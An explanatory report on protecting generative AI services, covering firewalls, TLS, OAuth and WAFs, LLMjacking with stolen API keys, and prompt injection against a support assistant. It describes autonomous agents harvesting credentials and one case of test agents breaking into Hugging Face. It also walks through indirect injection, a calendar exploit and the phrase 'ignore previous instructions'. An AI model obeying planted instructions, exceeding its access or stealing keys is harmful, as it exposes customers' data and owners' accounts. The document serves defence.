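# Protecting generative AI against unauthorised access: what firewalls, security protocols and newer safeguards can and cannot do

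## What has to be protected, and what do ordinary security tools check?

Generative AI services use a trained model to turn a request, usually in plain language, into text, images or program code. Companies use them to answer customers, write software and search their own files, so the services now handle private data and often have tools to act on it. Unauthorised access means any use of the service, that data or the model that the owner has not allowed.

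Firewalls filter traffic, encryption hides its contents, logins and secret keys identify the caller, and permissions limit what each caller may do. These defences are much older than language models, and an AI service needs all of them. But they check only specific things about a request, such as where it comes from or whether its key is valid, and a request can pass every check and still do harm.

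### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model, and an inference provider is a company that runs models on its own machines and sells the answers. During inference, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses these to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

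The prompt usually contains more than the user's message. The application puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it, often together with documents or database records relevant to the question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many weaknesses of such applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing inside the model distinguishes the two either, because it only predicts the next token. A model can therefore treat a sentence that an attacker planted in a document as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

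### A support assistant

Suppose a company sets up an assistant to handle customer email. The assistant is an ordinary program on the company's servers, and it uses a model hosted by an inference provider. A gateway between the two passes the company's requests to one or more models and stores the keys needed to use them. An email travels through this system as follows.

1. A customer writes to the support address, and the message lands in the company's mailbox.
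2. The assistant fetches the message.
3. The assistant joins the message to its system prompt and sends the text to the gateway, which forwards it to the inference provider.
4. The model's output contains a request for the customer's order history. The assistant runs that query on the customer database and sends the result to the model by the same route.
5. The model's next output is a draft reply, which the assistant emails to the customer.

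No employee takes part unless the company decides that one should.

### What an intruder may want

The simplest thing an attacker can gain is use of the service. Providers charge for the text they process, so anyone who can send requests in the company's name runs a model at the company's expense. The prompts and answers are also valuable to an attacker because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, along with the system prompt. The data and tools the assistant can reach also need protection, in this case a customer database and the ability to send mail in the company's name.

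An attacker might also want to change the model's behaviour, for instance by tampering with its training data so that a certain phrase triggers a wrong answer. The model's weights need protection too, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model elsewhere without paying the provider or following its rules. In the example, the company does not hold the weights, but its provider does.

Security engineers usually ask whether each asset stays secret, whether it stays correct (integrity) and whether its owner can use it when needed (availability). Stealing a copy of the customer database breaks its secrecy, changing the delivery addresses in it breaks its integrity, and flooding the assistant with requests until customers get no answer attacks its availability. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI along the same lines, though it uses the word "privacy" for secrecy, and adds a fourth attacker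 goal called misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. Misuse doesn't fit well into the older scheme, because a paying customer who words a dangerous request so that the model answers it hasn't copied or altered any asset or kept anyone else from using the service.

The attacker's starting point also matters. An outsider without access must first steal a credential or find a flaw in the software, and logins and firewalls exist largely to prevent this. A customer, employee or program with valid access passes those checks and can then do something the owner never intended.

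This distinction is less clear for the support assistant. NIST describes attackers by what they control. They may be able to send queries, change documents the model will take in, alter training data or modify the model's weights. Anyone who writes to the support address controls a document that the model will take in, without having an account with the company, stealing anything or logging in.

### The email arrives

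A network firewall admits or blocks traffic between networks. NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) describes its core, the packet filter. Data crosses a network in small packets, and the filter checks each packet's source and destination addresses, protocol, direction and port (a number that identifies the service on the receiving machine) against a list of rules, but does not examine its content. Most firewalls add stateful inspection, which keeps a table of open connections and drops any packet marked as part of a connection that isn't in the table. The guidelines advise organisations to block all traffic that their rules do not explicitly allow.

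A firewall checks very little of an incoming email. If the company runs its own mail server, the firewall has to admit traffic on the mail port so that customers can write to the company. An application firewall, which can interpret the mail protocol, can refuse a message with a forbidden type of attachment, such as an executable file. A message that contains only text passes both firewalls. If a cloud service such as Gmail hosts the mailbox, the message goes straight to that service without passing through the company's firewall.

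### The assistant fetches it

The mail service makes two checks before it lets the assistant fetch the message. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, as when an employee logs in with her password. Authorisation then determines what that user or program may do, such as read the support mailbox but not the finance director's.

The crude way to let a program into a mailbox is to give it the employee's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets far broader access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one of the programs exposes everything the password protects.

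OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with a token. In his example, a woman wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and she approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents what the service may access and for how long. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks that it is valid and returns the photos without the printing service ever learning her password.

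The support assistant gets access in the same way, with an administrator in place of the woman and the mail service in place of the photo site. Each time the assistant later fetches data, the mail service checks its token. Hardt's specification allows a service to demand further proof from whoever presents a token, but does not define that proof. In the basic scheme, an unauthorised person who obtains a valid token can therefore use it just as the assistant can, until it expires or the owner revokes it.

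The company can limit the token's scope to apply least privilege, the rule that each person or program should have only the access its task needs. Among the scopes Google publishes for Gmail, one allows a program to view messages and settings, and another only to send mail. A much broader one allows it to read, write, send and permanently delete everything in the mailbox. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. The support assistant needs to read and send mail, so the company can grant the first two scopes and withhold deletion. However, the permission to send does not restrict who receives the mail.

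### The text goes to the model

The assistant calls the gateway over HTTPS, which is web traffic inside TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out the current standard. The IETF, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, reissued it in May 2026 with minor changes. A connection opens with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on fresh encryption keys. The server then normally sends a certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key, which proves that the client has reached the server named in the certificate. From then on, only the two endpoints can read the traffic, and both can detect any alteration to it.

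These guarantees are meant to hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network between the endpoints. TLS does not hide the length of the data unless the endpoints add padding. It always authenticates the server, but authenticating the client is optional. TLS protects data only in transit and does not check whether the content is harmful, so a malicious email gets the same protection as an honest one.

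In this arrangement the gateway is an endpoint. It resembles what NIST's firewall guidelines call an application-proxy gateway, which never lets two machines connect directly. The client connects to the proxy, and the proxy makes a separate connection to the destination. Some of these proxies decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again. A model gateway that reads prompts to route or log them has to do the same, so the customer's email exists there in plain text. Anyone who runs the gateway, or breaks into it, can read the email without breaking TLS.

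A web application firewall (WAF) may stand in front of the gateway or the provider's service. *Web Application Firewall*, a page from the software security foundation OWASP, defines it as a filter that applies a set of rules to an HTTP conversation. The rules generally cover common attacks such as SQL injection, where someone types database commands into a form field, and cross-site scripting, where someone plants code in a page that other people will open. Cisco's *What is a web application firewall (WAF)?* adds that a WAF usually receives each request on the server's behalf before passing it on, so it can also inspect encrypted web traffic.

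Unlike a packet filter, a WAF examines content, looking for signs of attacks on web software. It might flag a customer complaint that includes a database error message, but an email asking in good English for someone else's order history contains nothing for its rules to match. TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer* describes a newer product for this gap, the AI firewall, which vendors sell as a filter for the meaning and intent of prompts and answers.

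The inference provider still has to establish whose request this is. Since TLS does not require the client to identify itself, the gateway sends an API key, a secret string that lets anyone with a copy use the service at the owner's expense. The provider looks up the key, finds the company's account, checks that it is in good standing and bills it. The key does not show which employee, program or customer email prompted the request.

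Keeping the provider's key in the gateway does have one benefit. The assistant needs only a credential for the gateway, and if that credential leaks, the company can cancel it without cutting off other programs that use the same provider.

### The database query and the reply

When the model's output calls for an order history, the request goes to the company's own database. A network firewall is more useful here than it was for the incoming email, because it can refuse connections to the database from every machine except the assistant's server. But this works only if the traffic passes through the firewall. NIST's firewall guidelines warn that traffic between two machines inside a network may never pass through the firewall at its edge, and for this reason they describe firewalls that run on individual servers.

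The database then authenticates the assistant's account and checks what that account may do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the standard advice that a program that only looks things up should be able to read the tables it needs but not add, change or delete records. The database should enforce this limit, because a rule in the system prompt is just more text for the model to process. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an assistant with broad permissions, asked to update one customer's contact details, might change the wrong record or export more data than intended.

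Read-only access protects the integrity of the database but does much less to keep its contents secret. The assistant has to be able to look up any customer who might write in, so a query for the wrong customer's history still uses an authorised account, a permitted connection and a permitted command. OWASP recommends running each action with the permissions of the specific user the program is acting for. That works well when the user has logged in, but a customer who has only sent an email has not, and the sender's address is weak evidence of identity.

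Sending replies raises a similar difficulty. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's email and can also send messages. A malicious email makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. OWASP recommends removing the sending function, using a read-only OAuth scope, or having a person review each draft and press "send". An assistant that only summarises email would work just as well with either of the first two, but the support assistant exists to send replies. The company can therefore have staff review each reply, which takes up some of the time it hoped to save, or cap how many messages the assistant can send in an hour, which limits the damage without preventing it.

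A firewall that filters outgoing traffic (egress) can limit the assistant's server to a short list of destinations, so that data cannot go directly to an unknown machine. But the list has to include the mail service, and the connection to that service looks the same from outside whether the message goes to the customer or to a thief.

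## How do intruders get in with stolen or misused credentials?

The support company can restrict where its own server sends data, but this does not stop a thief who copies the gateway's API key and calls the inference provider directly from another machine. Those requests never cross the company's network, so its firewall cannot block them.

The provider has a firewall too, but it has to accept web traffic from almost any address because paying customers connect from offices, homes and rented cloud machines all over the world. TLS and a WAF handle the thief's request like any of the company's own, and because the key is valid, the provider runs the model. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains that the provider treats such calls as normal consumption and charges the customer for them.

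Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints. An endpoint is a network address where a service receives requests, and an exposed one may accept them from anyone who finds it, without a key.

### From a leaked key to a resold model

Much of what is known about the thieves' methods comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant worked on several of these cases in 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

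According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, thieves most often got in with a cloud credential, such as the key of a service account (an account that belongs to a program), an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, or the token that keeps a user logged in. One group collected API keys that developers had left in public code. Another, which Google tracks as UNC6993, set up a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. Because the token was issued after login, the group didn't need the password or the second factor.

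Developers also paste keys into prompts, and some malware now searches their computers for AI tools' configuration files, which often contain keys in readable form, as @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes. In a case that Sysdig investigated, a company had left cloud keys in a public storage folder along with documents for its own AI models. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports that the intruder used those keys to gain full administrative control in under ten minutes. Attackers also target exposed endpoints. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions on AI infrastructure between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine.

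Intruders then test their access. The group that collected keys from GitHub sent requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* explains that attackers who probed decoys run by the security company GreyNoise asked questions such as how many states the US has, to learn which model was behind the endpoint.

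If a stolen credential doesn't include permission to use a model, the thief may have to raise its privileges. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker had a long-term cloud key, checked what it allowed and found the models blocked. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, added permissions and used the administrative console to complete the steps the cloud service requires before a customer can use a model. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until the service's rate limits slowed the attacker down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers.

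Organisations that haven't bought any AI service are still vulnerable to this. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders switched them on. Some intruders also created backdoor accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. Intruders can also gain higher privileges through gateways. One used a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that attackers have also compromised in other ways, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

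@IT describes a case from an earlier Google report, from September 2026, in which an intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder enabled a Gemini service, installed gateway software, published it to the internet and changed the firewall so that outsiders could reach it. The intruder also requested a larger allowance of graphics processors. Firewall rules in a cloud account are settings, so anyone with a credential that has enough permissions can change them.

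The last step is resale. Google's researchers found that one set of criminals tends to break in while another runs "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, so the researchers infer that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. They also traced a supplier of stolen keys to the service. That supplier made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges.

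Other resellers try to stay unnoticed. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes proxies that spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of stolen credentials so that no account's bill rises enough to alarm its owner. One proxy that Sysdig recorded in early 2025 held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone.

Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some of Mandiant's cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. These are the worst losses among companies that called in a professional response team, so they are a poor guide to the typical theft. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes thieves who started at 11 p.m. on a Friday and had run up $449 in charges for a startup founder by the next morning.

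### The platform breaches of October and November 2026

Many developers rent a platform to run their applications and store their keys there as environment variables, which are settings a program reads while it runs. An intruder who breaks into the platform may be able to take the keys of all its customers, which is faster than stealing them one company at a time.

Wiz, a security company that Google owns, published a list of nine such platforms on 30 October 2026. It began with Fireworks AI, an inference provider that detected its incident on 6 October, and ended with the hosting company Northflank. Wiz then added five more, including Nvidia's Brev and the blockchain host Chainstack, and Infobae counted 14 in total. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* counts 15. The list covers platforms that disclosed an incident, so it misses any that didn't disclose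 or detect one. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and not enough evidence to attribute the incidents to a single group.

Wiz also traced two companies' keys after a breach at one of these platforms. In both cases the first unauthorised use came within 30 minutes of the theft. It was a single request from a home internet address that someone was using to test keys from several organisations at the same time.

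The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, heavy use began, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers. About 90% of them succeeded. The second key, which was restricted, surfaced seven days after the theft in what looked like a reseller's pool. One address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Wiz estimated that the two thefts together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

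Infobae does not report what restrictions the second key had. A larger share of calls failed than with the first key, perhaps four in ten compared with one in ten. The restrictions may have caused this, or the service may have been refusing calls that came too fast. The restrictions still allowed a million successful calls from a single address in about the length of an afternoon and evening. Limiting the key to the company's own addresses would have stopped all of these calls, as long as the reseller was calling from elsewhere.

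The hosting company Railway reported that, in a breach that began on 20 October, an intruder used a previously unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' software to read a credential stored there. Railway had meant this credential for narrow jobs such as uploading finished software packages, but an internal workflow system also accepted it, and the intruder used that system to get a copy of Railway's source code. The intruder then found a misconfigured login mechanism in the code that issued temporary cloud credentials, as TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* describes. The intruder used those credentials to reach a database of customers' environment variables and the means of decrypting them.

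Railway estimates that the intruder decrypted the variables of at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000 workspaces. Its database logs show queries for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Unauthorised use of those keys came to an estimated $740,000. Railway suspects that the buyers wanted them for distillation, training one model on the answers of another. It has not established who ran the resale.

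Who pays for this depends on the provider. iTnews reports that when Railway published its account, Amazon and Google had begun issuing refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims one at a time, and Anthropic was still in talks. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many inference providers, kept to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not.

The break-in at Chainstack took less skill. The intruder came in through a monitoring page on a test system, which still had its default administrator password and was open to the internet. According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), the intruder then found machine credentials that worked on the live systems, and reached those systems three days later.

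### AI agents that look for keys

Decoys provide some of the best evidence on the early steps. A canary token is a fake secret that its owner plants so that any attempt to use it reveals a theft. The security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) reports in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* that six rented Google Cloud machines took 53 fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days. The machines tried to use the credentials on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft.

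Amazon runs decoys on a much larger scale, in a network called MadPot. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software there rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). For all other technologies, the increase was around 80%. The median time before a new decoy received its first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Because these figures come from decoys, they show how soon an exposed server attracts attackers but not how many real servers were breached.

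In one case the decoy was a fake MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through a shared protocol. A visitor picked the tool that issued cloud credentials and tested those credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that the visitor asked for a Bedrock key and tried five ways to extract the planted data. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent.

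Amazon got the clearest view of such agents by accident. Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November, MadPot captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a network's defences with AI. Some of MadPot's decoys imitated services that give access to language models. Agents have to send a model the text they are working on, so those that called these decoys sent Amazon their own notes and instructions.

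The notes, as recounted in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, described agents that searched for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The stolen keys then paid for the models that ran the search. The agents' operators told them to grade each credential by what it gave access to. Gateways were a favourite target because one gateway can hold keys for every provider it serves. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also points out this concentration of keys.

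Agents may record successes they did not have, and Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that Amazon could not verify every outcome. But a separate investigation found a campaign that worked in much the same way. The security company CloudSEK counted more than 50,000 credentials, including nearly 3,000 keys to AI services, taken from over 19,000 servers between 9 and 19 November, according to ETN's *Tekoäly varasti 50 000 digitaalista avainta*. Those thieves also used their victims' AI services to continue the campaign. Agents can do harm without a criminal operator too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

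### Can a developer confine a model to approved users?

Most victims of LLMjacking lose money. But when a developer has judged a model too dangerous for general release, the developer wanted to prevent the access itself.

In May 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, the developer of Grok, had left an API key in public code on GitHub. Anyone who found the key by searching GitHub could have used it to access dozens of models, including unreleased ones and some that xAI had apparently adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed credentials, had warned the employee at the start of March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

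Anthropic tried to be stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it offered to selected organisations in April 2026. That same month, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The account of how the group got in comes from Bloomberg's source, who said that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and used the access that came with the job, and that the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

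If the source is right, someone misused a valid credential rather than stealing one, and a login check would have accepted it. Guessing the model's address could only work if knowing it was enough, or nearly enough, to reach the model from inside the vendor's systems. An unpublished address keeps out only people who don't know it, so the model's service also needs to check whether each person is allowed to use that model.

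AWS, Amazon's cloud business, vets access to Mythos Preview on Bedrock by organisation. It describes the programme as a gated preview for an initial allow-list, with account staff contacting the organisations on the list. Nobody can simply switch the model on from an unlisted customer's account, as the intruders in Mandiant's cases did with ordinary AI services. This is safer than open sale, but once an organisation is on the list, its own administrators decide which employees and programs may call the model. Anyone who takes over one of those accounts can call it too, and so can a contractor who has an account for some other purpose if the administrators set permissions too broadly.

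The resale market makes this worse because it is designed to let people use a model through an account in someone else's name. Dark Reading found people in Russia, Iran and China using such proxies to get around national bans on ChatGPT. Thieves had access to DeepSeek's R1 the day after its release in January 2025, but any paying customer could use that model, so the speed is weak evidence of how long a short allow-list would hold. A provider with few approved organisations can know each one and ask about odd use, which it cannot do for millions of accounts. Approval also narrows the set of credentials worth stealing, though it cannot ensure that only approved people use them.

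### What each defence would have stopped

**Phishing-resistant login** makes it harder for an intruder to log in as someone else. A passkey or hardware security key holds a private key and uses it to sign a challenge tied to the real website's address, so a lookalike site collects nothing it can reuse. Such a login would have protected Chainstack's monitoring page, because the default password would no longer have been enough. It would not have protected the visitors to UNC6993's portal, who handed over tokens from sessions they had already opened. Stolen API keys also bypass it, because a program presents its key without anyone logging in. It would not have stopped the contractor in Bloomberg's account either, because the contractor had a valid login.

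Requiring further proof from the caller, which the OAuth specification permits but does not define, would help against stolen tokens. For example, the service can require the caller to sign each request with a private key that stays on the original machine. A token copied from a web form then won't work elsewhere, though an intruder who controls the machine can still send requests from it.

**Short-lived credentials** can expire before thieves resell them. Thieves held Wiz's two keys for four and seven days before the heavy use began, and a credential that lasted an hour would have expired well before then. Short-lived credentials do little against the fastest thieves, who tried hrbrmstr's fake credentials within ten seconds. They also fail when the intruder holds something that can issue new ones. CrowdStrike's attacker used a long-term key to get temporary credentials, and the attacker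 at Railway got them through the misconfigured login and used them to get closer to the customers' keys.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog found long-lived Gemini keys at nearly half of the organisations using the model. Datadog advises them to drop these keys where the cloud service allows it and have each program call the model under its own short-lived identity. This is easiest when the program and the model run in the same cloud. An application hosted on Railway that calls an outside provider may have no alternative to a stored key.

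**Scoped keys** limit what a thief can do with a stolen key that works. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, which can require access that the public doesn't have. GajShield, a firewall vendor, recounts that thieves took one of METR's keys and used up credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only on public models, so the thieves couldn't reach unreleased models or any model's hidden reasoning, but this restriction didn't limit their spending. By contrast, a single xAI employee's leaked key gave access to dozens of private models.

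For the support assistant, it would help to limit the key to one model and bar it from creating further keys or enabling new services. UNC6993 tried to do both with stolen keys and ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. If the provider offers it, a limit on source addresses would also block a thief's test request. The thieves Wiz described tested their keys from a home internet connection that no customer's server would use. Columbus Post reports that Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, investigated the theft of a token with no address restriction or rate limit and saw about 400 requests to dump databases within an hour. The systems that receive a credential also have to enforce its limits. Railway intended its build credential for a narrow purpose, but another system accepted it.

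**Spending caps** are the last safeguard to take effect, and they limit heavy use. A hard cap of $1,000 would have prevented Jet Night's supplier from running up nearly $1 million. The cap needs to be in money because the number of calls is a poor guide to cost. That supplier's calls cost the victim just under $2 each on average, while the successful calls in Wiz's two cases come to roughly six cents each. The thief must also be unable to raise the cap or get around it. One intruder in Google's report repeatedly created and deleted accounts to get around rate limits while watching the victim's billing page, and the intruder in the September case asked for larger quotas.

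BreachLock's founder, quoted in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), recommends separate keys for each project, with caps set at the provider, so that a breach of one tool doesn't expose every account the organisation owns. Companies have a reason to resist caps, because a support assistant that reaches its cap stops answering customers, so a thief who cannot take much money can still take the service offline. Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also observes in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* that companies that want their developers to experiment often give them high limits and broad permissions.

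**Anomaly alerts** based on volume miss a test that consists of a single tiny request, and they would probably have missed the 14 to 120 daily calls on Wiz's first key. An alert for a new source IP address would have had a good chance of catching both, four days before the bill arrived. The provider is better placed than any customer to notice one home IP address trying several organisations' keys, since each customer sees only one harmless request. A planted canary token gives an even clearer signal, because no legitimate program would use it.

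A person or program then has to act on the alert. The founder in Mint's story received about 50 emails overnight, each for a few dollars, and read them after the money had gone. Charges can reach six figures in a day, so an alert does little to limit the loss if nobody reads it until office hours. The provider or gateway therefore has to suspend the key automatically, even though this will sometimes cut off a legitimate program.

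**Prompt revocation** makes a stolen key useless, whatever stage the thief has reached. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which Google's researchers attribute to victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys. After intruders broke into OpenCode, a coding tool whose online console stored users' keys, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought were exposed, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au atacat un instrument AI folosit de programatori*. Some users had already lost hundreds of dollars or more. Revoking Wiz's first key at any time in the first three days would have prevented nearly all the cost, so a platform harms its customers when it delays telling them about a breach.

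Customers can also think they have revoked a key when they haven't. Fireworks warned its users that deleting a key from a platform leaves the original valid until they cancel it with the provider that issued it. If the intruder has already created backdoor accounts, as some did in Mandiant's cases, those keep working after the key is cancelled, and the company has to find and remove each one.

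## Why does a malicious prompt pass an ordinary firewall?

An attacker who wants the support company's customer records may not need a stolen key. The assistant already has valid credentials for the model, the database and the mailbox, and anyone can send it text. If that text can change what the assistant does, the attacker can use those credentials through the assistant.

### Direct and indirect injection

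The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, comparing it to SQL injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks by the attacker's relationship to the victim. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the application later retrieves and adds to the prompt. A single planted page can affect everyone whose application reads it. The instructions can also be in images or sound if the model accepts them.

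David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview, and the model may follow it.

Suppose a fraudster emails the support address about a late parcel and includes a paragraph telling the assistant to look up another customer and put her address and recent orders in the reply. The assistant adds the whole email to its system prompt, as it does with every email. If the model follows these instructions, it outputs a query for the other customer's record. The assistant then runs the query from its own database account, returns the result to the model and emails the finished draft to the fraudster.

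The fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, because the assistant's normal work includes looking up orders and answering emails. Brodt and colleagues point out that an injection may be enough by itself when it asks for something the model would do anyway.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the assistant in this example a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into using them for him. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a real case that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant, Gemini. An attacker could send someone a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the recipient later asked Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule, Gemini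 read the description, wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event. The attacker had no right to see those meetings, but Gemini did because it was working for the recipient. Google has since fixed the flaw.

In an ordinary program, a developer can prevent this by making the program check who is behind each request and what that person is allowed to do. David C argues that language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", can't be fixed this way. When the support assistant's model outputs a request for an order history, nothing in that output reliably shows which sentence of the prompt led to it.

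### What each layer checks

The fraudster's email gets in, and the other customer's record gets out, although every check on the way works as its makers intended.

| Check | What it examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall at the mail server | Address, port, protocol, attachment type | A text message on the mail port |
| TLS to the gateway | The server's identity, and changes made in transit | The right server and unaltered text |
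| WAF at the gateway | Signs of known attacks on web software | A well-formed request with English sentences in it |
| The provider's key check | Whether the key is valid and the account in good standing | The company's own key |
| Database permissions | The account and the type of command | The assistant's account, reading a table it may read |
| Firewall on outgoing traffic | The destination | The company's mail service |

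Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* using the seven-layer model of networks, which runs from the physical cable (layer 1) up to the application (layer 7). Packet filters work at layers 3 and 4, and web application firewalls (WAFs) work at layers 4 to 7. A malicious prompt does harm through its meaning, which none of the seven layers covers, so the paper proposes an eighth, "semantic" layer for checking meaning.

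The paper lists other limits of WAFs. A WAF judges each request separately, so an attacker can spread a demand over several messages that each look harmless. A traditional WAF can also only allow or block, so it can't remove one phone number from an otherwise useful answer. The authors work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor with a commercial reason to stress these limits, but their account of what the older tools check matches NIST's and OWASP's.

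A company could write a WAF rule to block phrases like "ignore previous instructions". That would stop careless attackers, but David C warns against relying on such lists because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A rule against strange encodings would catch some disguised prompts, but not the fraudster's paragraph, which is in plain English. A broader rule would also block honest customers, many of whom ask for an order history. AI firewalls instead try to classify prompts by their meaning.

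### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the company's website has a box where customers type an order number. A carelessly written program inserts whatever the visitor types into a command and sends the result to the database. If a visitor adds SQL after the number, it becomes part of the command, and the database runs it.

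Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, and the database works out what the command does. The program then sends the order number separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything the visitor typed as a value to look up, even if it is valid SQL. This method doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also works against ones that nobody has thought of yet.

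A prompt has no such placeholder. The assistant can put the email in a separate field or wrap it in tags, but the model still predicts each token from all the text together. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He also worries that companies now adding language models to most of their software could cause a similar wave of attacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer defaults.

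Brodt and colleagues add two more differences between SQL injection and prompt injection. SQL injection has a predictable outcome, but the same malicious prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a company learns very little from trying an attack once and seeing it fail. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to use.

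Developers can train a model to give the operator's rules priority over anything in an email that looks like a command. David C lists this among the approaches under study, and he accepts that some techniques, such as marking which parts of a prompt are data, make injection harder. But he objects that this kind of training imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a system that has no such distinction internally. The training lowers the chance that the model obeys a planted instruction, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for the database to run what a visitor typed as a command.

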